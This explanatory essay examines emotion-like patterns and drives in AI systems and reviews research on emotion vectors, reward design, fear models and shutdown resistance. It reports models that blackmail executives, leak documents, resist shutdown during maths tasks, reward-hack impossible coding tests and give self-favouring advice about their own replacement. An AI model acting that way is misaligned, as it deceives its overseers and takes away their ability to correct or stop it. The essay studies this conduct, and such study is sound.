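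The high dose of "anger" that made the model tell the whole company about the affair is harder to interpret. The result looks like blind rage, but strong steering can also damage a model's ability to write or think. Jeong steered a version of Llama, Meta's family of freely available models, with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Increasing the steering strength tenfold turned fairly normal text into incoherent text that was more than a hundred times harder to predict. Claude's message was evidently coherent enough to expose the affair, but a model with mildly damaged judgement could also have failed to see that a secret is more useful while it stays secret.

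These experiments all used a fictional company and an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely commits blackmail in such tests. They are good evidence that representations of emotions can push a model towards or away from misconduct, but they give little evidence of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

The second set of causal experiments, which didn't involve survival, tested whether the model would cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the program scores well without doing the job.

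One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. The shortcut passed the tests, but it would give wrong answers on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

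Steering towards "desperate" made this kind of cheating more common across a set of similar tasks, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. Subtracting "calm" also led to cheating, along with outbursts in capital letters and celebrations when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion.

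Someone reading only the text in those cases would have seen a calm engineer choosing a shortcut. So a composed tone is not good evidence that an agent is merely calculating, because something that works like desperation can be driving its behaviour.

*When emotion descriptors fail* argues instead that the word "desperate" may be misleading. It claims that some emotion vectors have taken on functions with no clear human equivalent, such as reward hacking. During post-training, developers reward the model for solving problems and penalise it for various other things, and these demands sometimes conflict. The essay suggests that the apparent desperation comes partly from having very few acceptable outputs left.

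Reward hacking seems to have human equivalents, though. Students copy answers when they can't solve the problem, and employees under pressure manipulate their figures. The essay is more convincing about where the tendency comes from. A model could have learned from human writing that desperate people take shortcuts, and then learned from its own training which shortcuts to take. The steering results can't separate these two influences, because the researchers steered a model that had already been through both stages.

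### What comes from pretraining

If the patterns come from human writing, they should exist before post-training begins. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training and concluded that it largely inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining, while post-training changes when they are active. Post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and made intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. *When emotion descriptors fail* adds that "spite" also became less active, and that the researchers suspected training against flattery and open hostility was largely responsible.

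Jeong's experiments provide independent support for this view. One of his nine models was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and never went through post-training. He could still steer it from angry text to cheerful text. As he increased the steering strength, the probability of anger, as measured by a separate emotion classifier, fell from 0.945 to 0.041 in a single step. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to be an assistant with feelings, so it must have learned the difference between angry and cheerful writing from its training text.

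None of this proves that the blackmail came from pretraining. The vectors for desperation might come from human writing while the step from desperation to blackmail depends on something that happened later. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text with fewer stories about cornered people lashing out, and then put both in the blackmail scenario.

### Other models and emotion circuits

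Several groups have looked for the same vectors in open models and have mostly found them. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, extracted vectors for all 171 emotions from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and reproduced both the test with rising numbers and the link between emotions and preferences. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, one from Google's Gemma family, and found that the main difference among the vectors correlated with valence at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, close to the figure for Claude. But in the Gemma model the representation of valence was strong early in processing and collapsed later, so different models may use these patterns differently.

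*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a company's report on a larger Gemma model, also found that 171 vectors differed mainly in valence. *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B* used another method to find directions for valence and for arousal (how excited or calm an emotion is). Steering the model along one direction changed the text it generated without disturbing the other direction.

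Jeong had less success with the arrangement of the vectors. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" did not point in opposite directions in any of his models. This is most likely because he subtracted the activity on neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the activity on stories about other emotions. Happy and sad stories are both emotional, unlike neutral text, so his vectors would all share an emotional component and look more alike than they should. His steering still worked, with the separate classifier detecting a change in the intended direction in 37 of 40 cases.

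*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which predates the Claude study, gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. The researchers traced six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust) through a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They wrote short everyday situations with good, neutral and bad outcomes, such as a manager praising a report or sending it back, and told the model to respond in each emotion. From the model's activity, they calculated which components contributed most to each emotion. The components were neurons, which transform information at one point in the text, and attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

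They then switched off the two to four most important neurons in each layer of the model, which sharply weakened the representation of the emotion. Switching off as many as 128 weakened it only slightly more, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect. They also removed the instruction to sound emotional and stimulated the selected neurons and heads directly. The model's response then had the intended emotional tone in 99.65% of cases, compared with 91% for ordinary steering.

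The six emotions used mostly different neurons, with an average overlap of about 6%, but shared many attention heads, with an overlap of about 45%. The separation between neurons somewhat resembles Panksepp's view that emotions have their own circuits. But a developer might not be able to remove anger without affecting the other emotions, because of the attention heads they share.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they repeated the steering on Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows how often steering produced the intended tone.

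| Emotion | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, sadness, fear and disgust | 93–97% | Under 5% |
| Happiness | Over 99% | Over 92% |
| Surprise | 68% | Over 92% |

Wang and colleagues think that safety training probably made Qwen resistant to negative emotions. If so, the resistance was incomplete, because the model still sounded angry or afraid most of the time when they told it to. Jeong found that steering a smaller Qwen model's English text towards an emotion also produced Chinese words with a matching meaning, which post-training had not suppressed.

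Wang's experiments measured tone, using another language model to judge whether each response sounded angry or sad, with some checking by hand. An assistant can sound furious about a rejected report without doing anything to the manager who rejected it. The blackmail and cheating experiments on Claude bear much more directly on what an agent would do, but the replications described here didn't repeat them.

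### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

In their June 2026 commentary, Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts but deny that this amounts to functional emotion. They think that an emotion both interprets a situation, for example as a threat, and reorganises how a person deals with it. When someone becomes afraid, their attention narrows to the danger, they decide faster, they remember the frightening parts better and their body prepares to run. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade when the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross consider them part of the fear rather than effects of it.

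They give Claude partial credit for the first job because it detects the emotional significance of a conversation. But they are concerned that each emotion has one consistent vector. The brain activity behind human emotions varies a lot, so a consistent pattern looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion.

This part of the objection is not very strong. Each vector is an average over more than a thousand stories, so it would be a single pattern however much the individual stories differed. Researchers would have to compare separate instances of Claude's fear to find out whether it varies as much as a person's.

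The second part is more serious. Goldenberg and Gross point out that a language model performs the same fixed sequence of operations for every word it produces. They see no narrowing of attention, speeding up or lasting shift in motivation. They think the emotion vectors affect the output only in the way any other feature of the context would.

The steering results answer some of this. Goldenberg and Gross say they would want to see changes in attention, in processing speed, and in the type and likelihood of responses. Steering did change the type and likelihood of responses, in tasks as different as office blackmail and adding up numbers. It also changed what the model preferred to do, which is hard to distinguish from a change in motivation, at least in the short term. In some of the programming tasks, steering with "desperate" made the model cheat without mentioning desperation, whereas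 a mere representation of the word might be expected to make the model write about desperation.

Anthropic doesn't report measuring attention or speed in its steering experiments, but the fixed sequence of operations doesn't rule out changes in either. Attention heads weight earlier words differently depending on the text, so fear could in principle make a model give more weight to the threatening words. A model that writes out its reasoning before it acts can also deliberate for a longer or shorter time. Researchers could steer a model towards fear and count how many options it considers before choosing one.

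Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling for something to count as an emotion. They compare a language model to a crowd facing a common threat. The crowd's fear isn't located in any one person, but Goldenberg and Gross count it as a genuine collective emotion because the members all attend to the danger and decide faster. A language model could qualify in the same way if someone showed a sustained reorganisation of its processing.

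The evidence is weakest for sustained change. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are mostly local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is producing at that point. If Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. In the programming task, desperation built up over several failures and then subsided, much as it would in a person. But the earlier failures were all still in the text available to the model, so it could have worked out the appropriate level of desperation from scratch each time.

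How long the effects of these patterns last matters more for predicting what an agent will do than whether the patterns deserve the name "emotion". A person humiliated at work can stay angry for months and act on that anger when a chance comes up. If a model's anger depends on the text it is reading, the anger should disappear once the conversation moves on, and a new conversation should start without it. This is less certain for an agent that keeps notes on its work, because if the notes say that a manager tried to have it shut down, it will read about that again every time it opens them.

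## The view that agents built with innate drives would have them

If an agent resents a manager only because its notes mention him, deleting the notes should end the resentment. Anger that designers had written into the agent's reward function would be harder to remove, because the reward would keep shaping what the agent learned. Byrnes expects advanced AI to continue learning from reward as people do, and he bases his predictions about its motives on a model of how the human brain acquires motives.

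### A learning system and a set of instincts

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and an innate-drive system. The learning system makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. It starts out nearly blank, so its first outputs might only make a baby twitch, and experience gradually makes it useful. The innate-drive system consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify how it works, and it changes comparatively little during life. It runs some reflexes by itself and sends rewards to the learning system.

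On this model, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to impress one another because their rewards differ, even though the cortex learns in a similar way in both. Similarly, the same learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game its reward function scores.

The innate-drive system can't directly access what the cortex has learned. A mouse runs when a dark shape grows larger above it, which often means a bird is coming. Genes couldn't wire this response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which cells will represent birds. So the mouse has a second, cruder detector in its brainstem.

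People also fear things that genes could not specify, such as bankruptcy. Byrnes attributes this to circuits in the learning system, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the innate-drive system is about to do. Suppose a dog bites a child. The pain sets off an innate alarm, and an assessor learns to predict that alarm from the sight of a dog. Later, when the child thinks of visiting a house with a dog, the assessor predicts the alarm, and the innate-drive system reacts to the prediction. In this way, a few crude alarms can become attached to almost any idea.

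An essay in Asterisk magazine, by a writer who proposed a similar model in 2016, collects evidence for Byrnes's model. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Both findings fit the model, but the first fits Panksepp's theory equally well, and the essay calls the model "far from validated in its details". Byrnes admits that his model resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers sit on top of a reptilian core. He rejects that theory's anatomy and its account of evolution but keeps a division between learning and instinct.

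### Why Byrnes expects non-human motives

An AI built on this plan would need a reward function, and its programmers could put anything they liked in it. Byrnes calls the parts of a reward function innate drives and sorts the possible drives into three groups.

| What the reward function could include | Examples | Would developers include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever general intelligence requires | Curiosity, perhaps an urge to attend to people and language | Yes, or the AI wouldn't work |
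| The other human drives | Sympathy, a sense of fairness, fear of spiders | Only if somebody finds out how they work and persuades developers to add them |
| Anything else | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

Byrnes thinks intelligence doesn't require the human social drives, because some people seem to lack many of them. He has known sociopaths who understood science and other people, and who carried out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about ethics correctly, but the answers didn't motivate them.

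A developer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. This should work well at first. But once the agent is capable enough, it may find that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website, and that it can't do either if somebody switches it off. Developers could try to add a drive to do whatever the supervisor wants, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one. If they rewarded the agent whenever the supervisor pressed an "approve" button, for example, it might come to want the button pressed and care little about the supervisor.

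Jeff Hawkins, who also works on brain-inspired AI, divides the brain in much the same way but isn't worried. He argues that the learning system, like a map, has no goals of its own, so copying it should be safe. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to copy only the learning system, because it wouldn't do anything without rewards.

Byrnes agrees with LeCun and Zador that machines won't inherit our instincts. An AI that wanted only a larger bank balance wouldn't get angry or seek status, but Byrnes fears it because it wouldn't feel sympathy either. His argument that the drives must come from somewhere is strong, but his forecast that developers will choose dangerous ones is less certain, because it depends on how much effort they put into safety before their agents become powerful.

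### How one reward could produce kindness and status-seeking

Byrnes used to think that people had a separate innate drive to feel liked or admired. In *Social drives 2* he treats this wish as one effect of a broader "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant when a friend or somebody we admire feels good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. He thinks the reward has at least three effects:

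- People want to help their friends and get credit for it.
- They want others to like and admire them, which is the wish for prestige.
- They follow the norms of the people they look up to. Teenagers of 13 copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Compassion and the wish to be liked come from the same brain circuit. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes compassion as wanting another person to feel pleasure, and the wish to be liked as wanting that person to feel pleasure when thinking about you. A circuit that responds to the other person's feelings can produce both because it responds most strongly at moments such as just after they make eye contact, when they are usually thinking about you.

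The same reward may also lead somebody who wants approval to flatter people, hide bad news or take credit for other people's work. The circuit also has a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and when it switches to "enemy", that person's suffering becomes pleasant. In Byrnes's example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth is pressing for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy", and in the extreme case Alice gets angry and punishes her. An engineer who copied the whole circuit to get its kindness would copy this hostility too, which Byrnes would prefer to leave out. He attributes dominance to a different circuit, which underlies his proposed drive to feel feared.

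Byrnes argues that genes can't make status itself an innate goal because they don't determine where in the cortex the idea of status will end up. For the same reason, they can't wire a mouse's visual cortex to its escape response. He compares genes to a programmer who writes the code for training an image classifier from scratch. The programmer couldn't change that code to make the finished classifier confused only about the tyres of one model of car, because the classifier learns about tyres from its training pictures. In his view, genes must specify something simpler, such as a reaction to eye contact, and the wish for status develops from that.

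Some writers explain the same behaviour by saying that people are always seeking status and deceive themselves about it. Byrnes replies that people sometimes defend a principle when they expect only scorn for it, or care what a cartoon character would think of them. Both are easy to explain if imagined approval is also rewarding. But he concedes that the two theories predict mostly the same behaviour, and that nobody has identified the cells that would set "friend" or "enemy". His views are also changing quickly, and in June 2026 he added a notice to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his earlier essays, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

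Engineers can specify status, though genes may be unable to, because many programs already have a rank that a computer can read, such as a position on a leaderboard. An agent rewarded for its position could develop a more direct drive for rank than any animal has, and might act on it by doing better work or by sabotaging its rivals.

### Building fear into an agent

Engineers have already built something like fear to keep programs from repeating disasters they had learned to avoid. A common kind of game-playing program, the deep Q-network, estimates how much reward will follow from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from its recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid disasters, they disappear from that experience, so it can forget about them and repeat the actions that cause them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic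 Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't.

Their solution was to add a second network, the fear model, which they trained as follows:

1. The programmers decide what counts as a catastrophe, such as losing a life in a game.
2. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program saves the last few situations before it in a "danger" store. The number of steps it looks back is called the fear radius.
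3. It saves situations that didn't come shortly before a catastrophe in a "safe" store.
4. The fear model learns to tell them apart, using equal numbers from each store. For any new situation, it gives a probability between 0 and 1 that a catastrophe is near.

The program keeps its danger store permanently, so it can't forget old disasters. It then subtracts the fear model's output from the value it learns for each action:

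value = *r* + *Q* − *λF*

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *Q* is the estimated highest future reward from the next situation, *F* is the fear model's output for that situation, and *λ* is the "fear factor", which sets the weight given to fear.

One of Lipton's test games, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill that ends in a cliff at position 1. The player earns more the higher it stands, but it dies if it falls off the edge. Suppose the player is at 0.96 and the program has forgotten the cliff. The estimates and fear levels below are invented, but the fear factor of 40 is the one the researchers used for this game.

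| | Move up to 0.97 | Move down to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, *r* | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Estimated future reward, *Q* | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Fear, *F* | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value without fear | 50.96 | 50.46 |
| Value with a fear factor of 40 | 38.96 | 46.46 |

Adding fear makes the player retreat from the edge instead of climbing towards it. The difference in fear is 0.2 and the difference in estimated reward is 0.5, so any fear factor above 2.5 would make the player turn back.

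In the experiment, ordinary programs kept falling off the hill for as long as training continued, while all the programs with fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary program its past disasters more often didn't help. The fear radius mattered in Cart-Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some programs became afraid only about five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to save it. A radius of 20 gave them time to recover, and the better fear models gave moderate warnings of 0.1 to 0.5 along the way.

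The researchers also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Programs with fear scored higher in all three. They died less often in *Asteroids*, but about as often as ordinary programs in *Seaquest*, perhaps because they had learned to trade lives for points. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, an ordinary program scored no points in a few thousand attempts, while the one with fear learned to play. So a penalty for danger doesn't always make an agent more cautious.

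Lipton and colleagues also proved that fear lowers the average reward by no more than *λε*, where *λ* is the fear factor, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best strategy enters dangerous situations with probability at most *ε*. With a fear factor of 0.5 and a probability of 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005. The guarantee is useless when good work takes place close to danger. Lipton's example is a robot barber, which gives the closest shave when its blade is almost cutting the skin. At a fear factor of 40 and a probability of 30%, the limit is 12, although the agent can't earn more than 1.

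This fear model meets much of Adolphs's definition of fear, since it responds to threats, starts before the harm and causes defensive behaviour. But it doesn't have to protect the agent. Programmers could label an injury to a child as the catastrophe instead of damage to the robot, and the robot would then act as if it were afraid of hurting children. Researchers are still working on similar methods. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on the biology of the amygdala, hippocampus and frontal lobe to design a fear-like reward that the agent generates internally.

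### Avoidance that outlasts its cause

A permanent memory of danger is a problem if the danger goes away. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) studied simulated robots that search a grid for food and learn to penalize some squares after bad experiences. These learned penalties could produce lasting "phobic" avoidance, in which the robots took long detours even when they could see the whole map and a safe, shorter route was open.

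A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The direct route to the food takes 6 steps but crosses a square where the robot once got hurt, which now adds a penalty of 10. The robot scores the direct route at 16 and so takes the 14-step detour, even if somebody has since repaired the square. It would go back to the direct route only if the penalty fell below 8, which will never happen if the penalty falls only after safe visits. Lipton's fear model could get stuck in the same way, because an agent that avoids a place never collects evidence that the place is safe.

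Fear can also trap an agent in a loop when nothing threatens it. Howard describes a robot that always moves to the least frightening neighbouring square. It starts on square A, where its fear is 0.1, and moves to B, its least frightening neighbour, at 0.3. B's other neighbours are at 0.4, so the robot goes back to A and repeats this forever. Howard suggests a penalty for undoing the last move. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be more than 0.3 to break the loop.

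He doubts that such repairs are enough and proposes using an evolutionary program to generate difficult worlds that expose deeper failures. He calls these patterns "neurosis", which is a loose analogy, and grid robots are far simpler than people or language models. But they clearly show that an agent can keep avoiding something after the reason for avoiding it has gone, even when it has no human text to copy and the avoidance doesn't serve its goal.

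### Does autonomy require self-preservation?

The computer scientist Ali Minai thinks developers will have little choice but to build in innate drives. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that a useful general agent has to act without constant guidance, set its own subgoals and keep learning in a dangerous world. Animals can do this because they have drives. He treats self-preservation as the most basic drive and says it gives rise to more specific ones, including risk avoidance and dominance seeking. He concludes that people should expect no better behaviour from such agents than from decent humans and trained animals.

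Minai is right that an agent which takes no care of itself won't last long in a hazardous place. Robots are expensive, and one that learns from scratch can't use reasoning to avoid danger until it has learned something. Byrnes similarly thinks an AI needs innate curiosity early in training. Later it could seek information because it has learned that information is useful, so developers could probably turn the innate drive off. The same might be true of self-preservation. A robot could start with a built-in fear of falling and eventually avoid stairs because a fall would keep it from finishing its work.

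The argument is weaker as a claim about every autonomous agent. Minai defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf", which assumes much of what he wants to prove. An agent could be just as flexible on someone else's behalf. Also, his evidence comes from animals, all of which evolved, so it can't show whether their drives come from autonomy or from natural selection.

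He also doesn't explain in detail how self-preservation would lead to dominance. Fighting for rank is dangerous, so an agent that mainly wanted to survive might often do better to give way. Female Asian elephants, for example, protect themselves well enough without a clear hierarchy.

Designers whose agents do need drives could also choose social ones. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has become more optimistic about AI safety because of the maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. The Asterisk essay suggests that Byrnes's framework could turn this "wacky-sounding idea" into a speculative research programme.

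### How far this applies to language models

Developers don't train language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain trains itself. A language model has no separate set of instincts that keeps rewarding it while it is in use, and its knowledge is fixed after training. Byrnes doubts that such models will lead to general intelligence. Many AI researchers disagree, and the Asterisk essay accepts that if they are right, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

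In 2025, Minai likewise described language models as passive and without internal drives. This fairly describes how developers build them but predicts their behavior poorly, since several models tended to blackmail an executive even when nobody had assigned them a goal.

A language model differs most from a brain-like AI in its starting point, because it has already learned a lot from human text when reinforcement learning begins. Leaving anger out of its reward function therefore wouldn't keep anger out of the model, though that might work for a brain-like AI.

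But Byrnes's warning about easy, non-human rewards does apply to language models. Developers reward them for writing programs that pass tests, which is much more like rewarding an agent for its bank balance than like giving it an animal instinct. Claude's cheating on impossible programming tasks is roughly what he predicts for an agent with a crude reward.

Developers could also add something like Lipton's fear model to an agent based on a language model. They might label the deletion of a customer's database as a catastrophe and penalise steps that tend to come before one. But the fear model learns what precedes a catastrophe, whether or not it is the cause. If a developer labelled unexpected shutdowns as catastrophes, and an engineer usually sent a message a few steps before each one, the agent could learn to avoid the engineer.

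## Whether AI agents act as if they feared shutdown

Claude resorted to blackmail to prevent a shutdown, though nobody has reported labelling shutdowns as catastrophes when training it. This kind of behaviour could come from a learned pattern of fear, or from reasoning that a shutdown would stop the model from reaching its goal. Researchers have also suggested that the model may be misreading its instructions, for example when they tell it both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, without saying which matters more.

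These explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the situation.

| Change to the test | Learned fear | Calculation from a task | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | The model still resists | It complies | It complies |
| The model has no assigned task | It still resists | It complies, unless training gave it a goal | It complies |
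| The shutdown will also erase the model | It resists more | Little changes | Little changes |
| The instructions clearly put shutdown first | It may still resist | It complies if it cares more about instructions than about the task | It complies |

The predictions are rough, because a model could resist for more than one reason.

### The blackmail study

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested 16 models from several developers. In the main blackmail test, which combined a threat of replacement with a conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

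In the version without a conflict of goals, the threat alone could lead to blackmail. In a different scenario, which kept the conflict but removed the threat, some models leaked confidential documents. With neither the conflict nor the threat, the models almost never resorted to blackmail or leaked documents.

The study's best evidence for something like fear comes from the cases where models faced a threat but no conflict. Some models wrote simply that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, or doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, which looks more like calculation from a bad premise than fear.

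Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it believed the threat was real. Asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. So it probably wasn't blackmailing just because it thought it was being tested. But the model reached its own conclusion in each run rather than being assigned one, so whatever led it to that conclusion might also have affected whether it blackmailed.

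Anthropic's later study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three possible causes of this behavior in Claude 4. Claude's harmlessness training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, some other part of its training might have done so, or its safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it had little guidance on how to behave as an agent. In their view, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

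Some good evidence supports this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model had partly stopped acting as its trained character. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Misbehaviour also declined during later reinforcement learning, which suggests that stage wasn't the cause.

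The experiment that produced the drop to 19% comes close to directly testing whether text shapes this behaviour, but it doesn't prove where the blackmail came from, because good examples could suppress a tendency that had some other source. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the model may have copied fictional computers more than frightened people. The two influences are hard to separate, because writers tend to give fictional computers human motives and because steering Claude towards "desperate" made blackmail more common.

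### Palisade's shutdown tests

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a much simpler test than the blackmail scenario. Thorstad (2026) describes and criticises their test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

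The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the researchers added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs without advance warning and in 84% when the instructions said that a shutdown might come and that it should comply. When the team also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths and explained how to carry it out, the model complied in all 1,000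 runs.

Two further results are evidence against a fear of shutdown. The model still complied every time when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths, even without the clearer instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in both tests. We would expect a model that strongly feared shutdown to resist in at least some of these runs.

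But Gemini may not have believed that it was in danger. In runs without a warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in about a third of the cases where it didn't comply at once. There were fewer failures in runs with a warning, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them. Somebody in an escape room who hears that picking up a key will end the game might reasonably look for a way round it. If the model saw the shutdown as part of the puzzle, its calm about being wiped is weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat it believed.

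Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that they resisted mainly to complete the task. But it disagreed about how much the clearer instructions prove, because its own strongest wording hadn't eliminated resistance in every model, and because someone who searches long enough can probably find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording in its own test, where it worked less well than the team's version.

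Both groups therefore reject fear as the main explanation, and they disagree less than they seem to. Unclear instructions can explain why a model put the maths first, but not why it interfered with the shutdown. To do that, it had to work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing, which is the same reasoning as in the 10-day shutdown calculation. A clear instruction changed which goal the model served, but the model could still apply that reasoning to another goal.

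Whether this is reassuring depends on where an agent's goals come from. If they come mostly from its instructions, operators can put "always allow shutdown" at the top. They would have more trouble with a goal that training instilled. Operators also can't write a rule in advance against every harmful way to finish a task.

Thorstad doubts that the Palisade results show much about catastrophic risks, because they come from one study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Those points do limit what follows from the study. But he also suggests that the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted around nine times in ten until someone explicitly told them not to. Real operators may forget to give that instruction.

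Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. They found that none of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, and that the selection of studies probably favoured striking results.

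### Asking a model about its own replacement

The models in Palisade's tests had a task to finish. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave models no such task and looked for inconsistent advice. They told a model that it was a company's current system, showed it test scores for itself and a slightly better successor, and asked whether the company should switch. Then they showed the same model the same scores but told it that it was the successor. They counted a case as self-preservation only if the model recommended keeping the old system when told it was the old one, and switching when told it was the new one.

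A model that chose at random would vote for itself in both roles a quarter of the time and against itself in both roles equally often. The researchers found that models extremely rarely voted against themselves in both roles. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate at which models voted for themselves in both roles varied widely among 23 models. The rates included 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering.

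The researchers also changed how they described the situation to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

| Added to the prompt | Ordinary version | Version that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A mention of a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

This looks a little like human behaviour, in that an employee might fight harder against a rival than against a plan to retrain her for the same job. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests because the reasoning version's baseline varied by about 15 percentage points between repeated runs, and only its drop to 3.2% is clearly larger than this variation.

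The models might also have been acting as advocates rather than protecting themselves. To check this, the researchers asked them to judge the same scores as an outsider. When the successor was only slightly better, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly recommended keeping the old system in this neutral role too. In those cases, the verdict it gave as the successor was the one that differed, which looks more like advocacy than fear. For the most biased models, though, the verdict that differed from the neutral one was usually the one they gave as the current system. Several models also kept defending the current system when the prompt said it was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code.

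Good judgement alone doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score. In another test, it agreed to be replaced by nearly every competitor in 51 to 100% of trials, including by models with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training overcorrected it. An agent like that might be easy to shut down, but a company shouldn't rely on its advice about which system to buy.

### The anxiety questionnaire

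In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues tried to measure something like fear more directly. They had GPT-4 read traumatic stories and then answer part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard psychological questionnaire. That part has 20 items about how a person feels "right now". GPT-4 gave more anxious answers after the stories, and relaxation exercises partly reversed the change.

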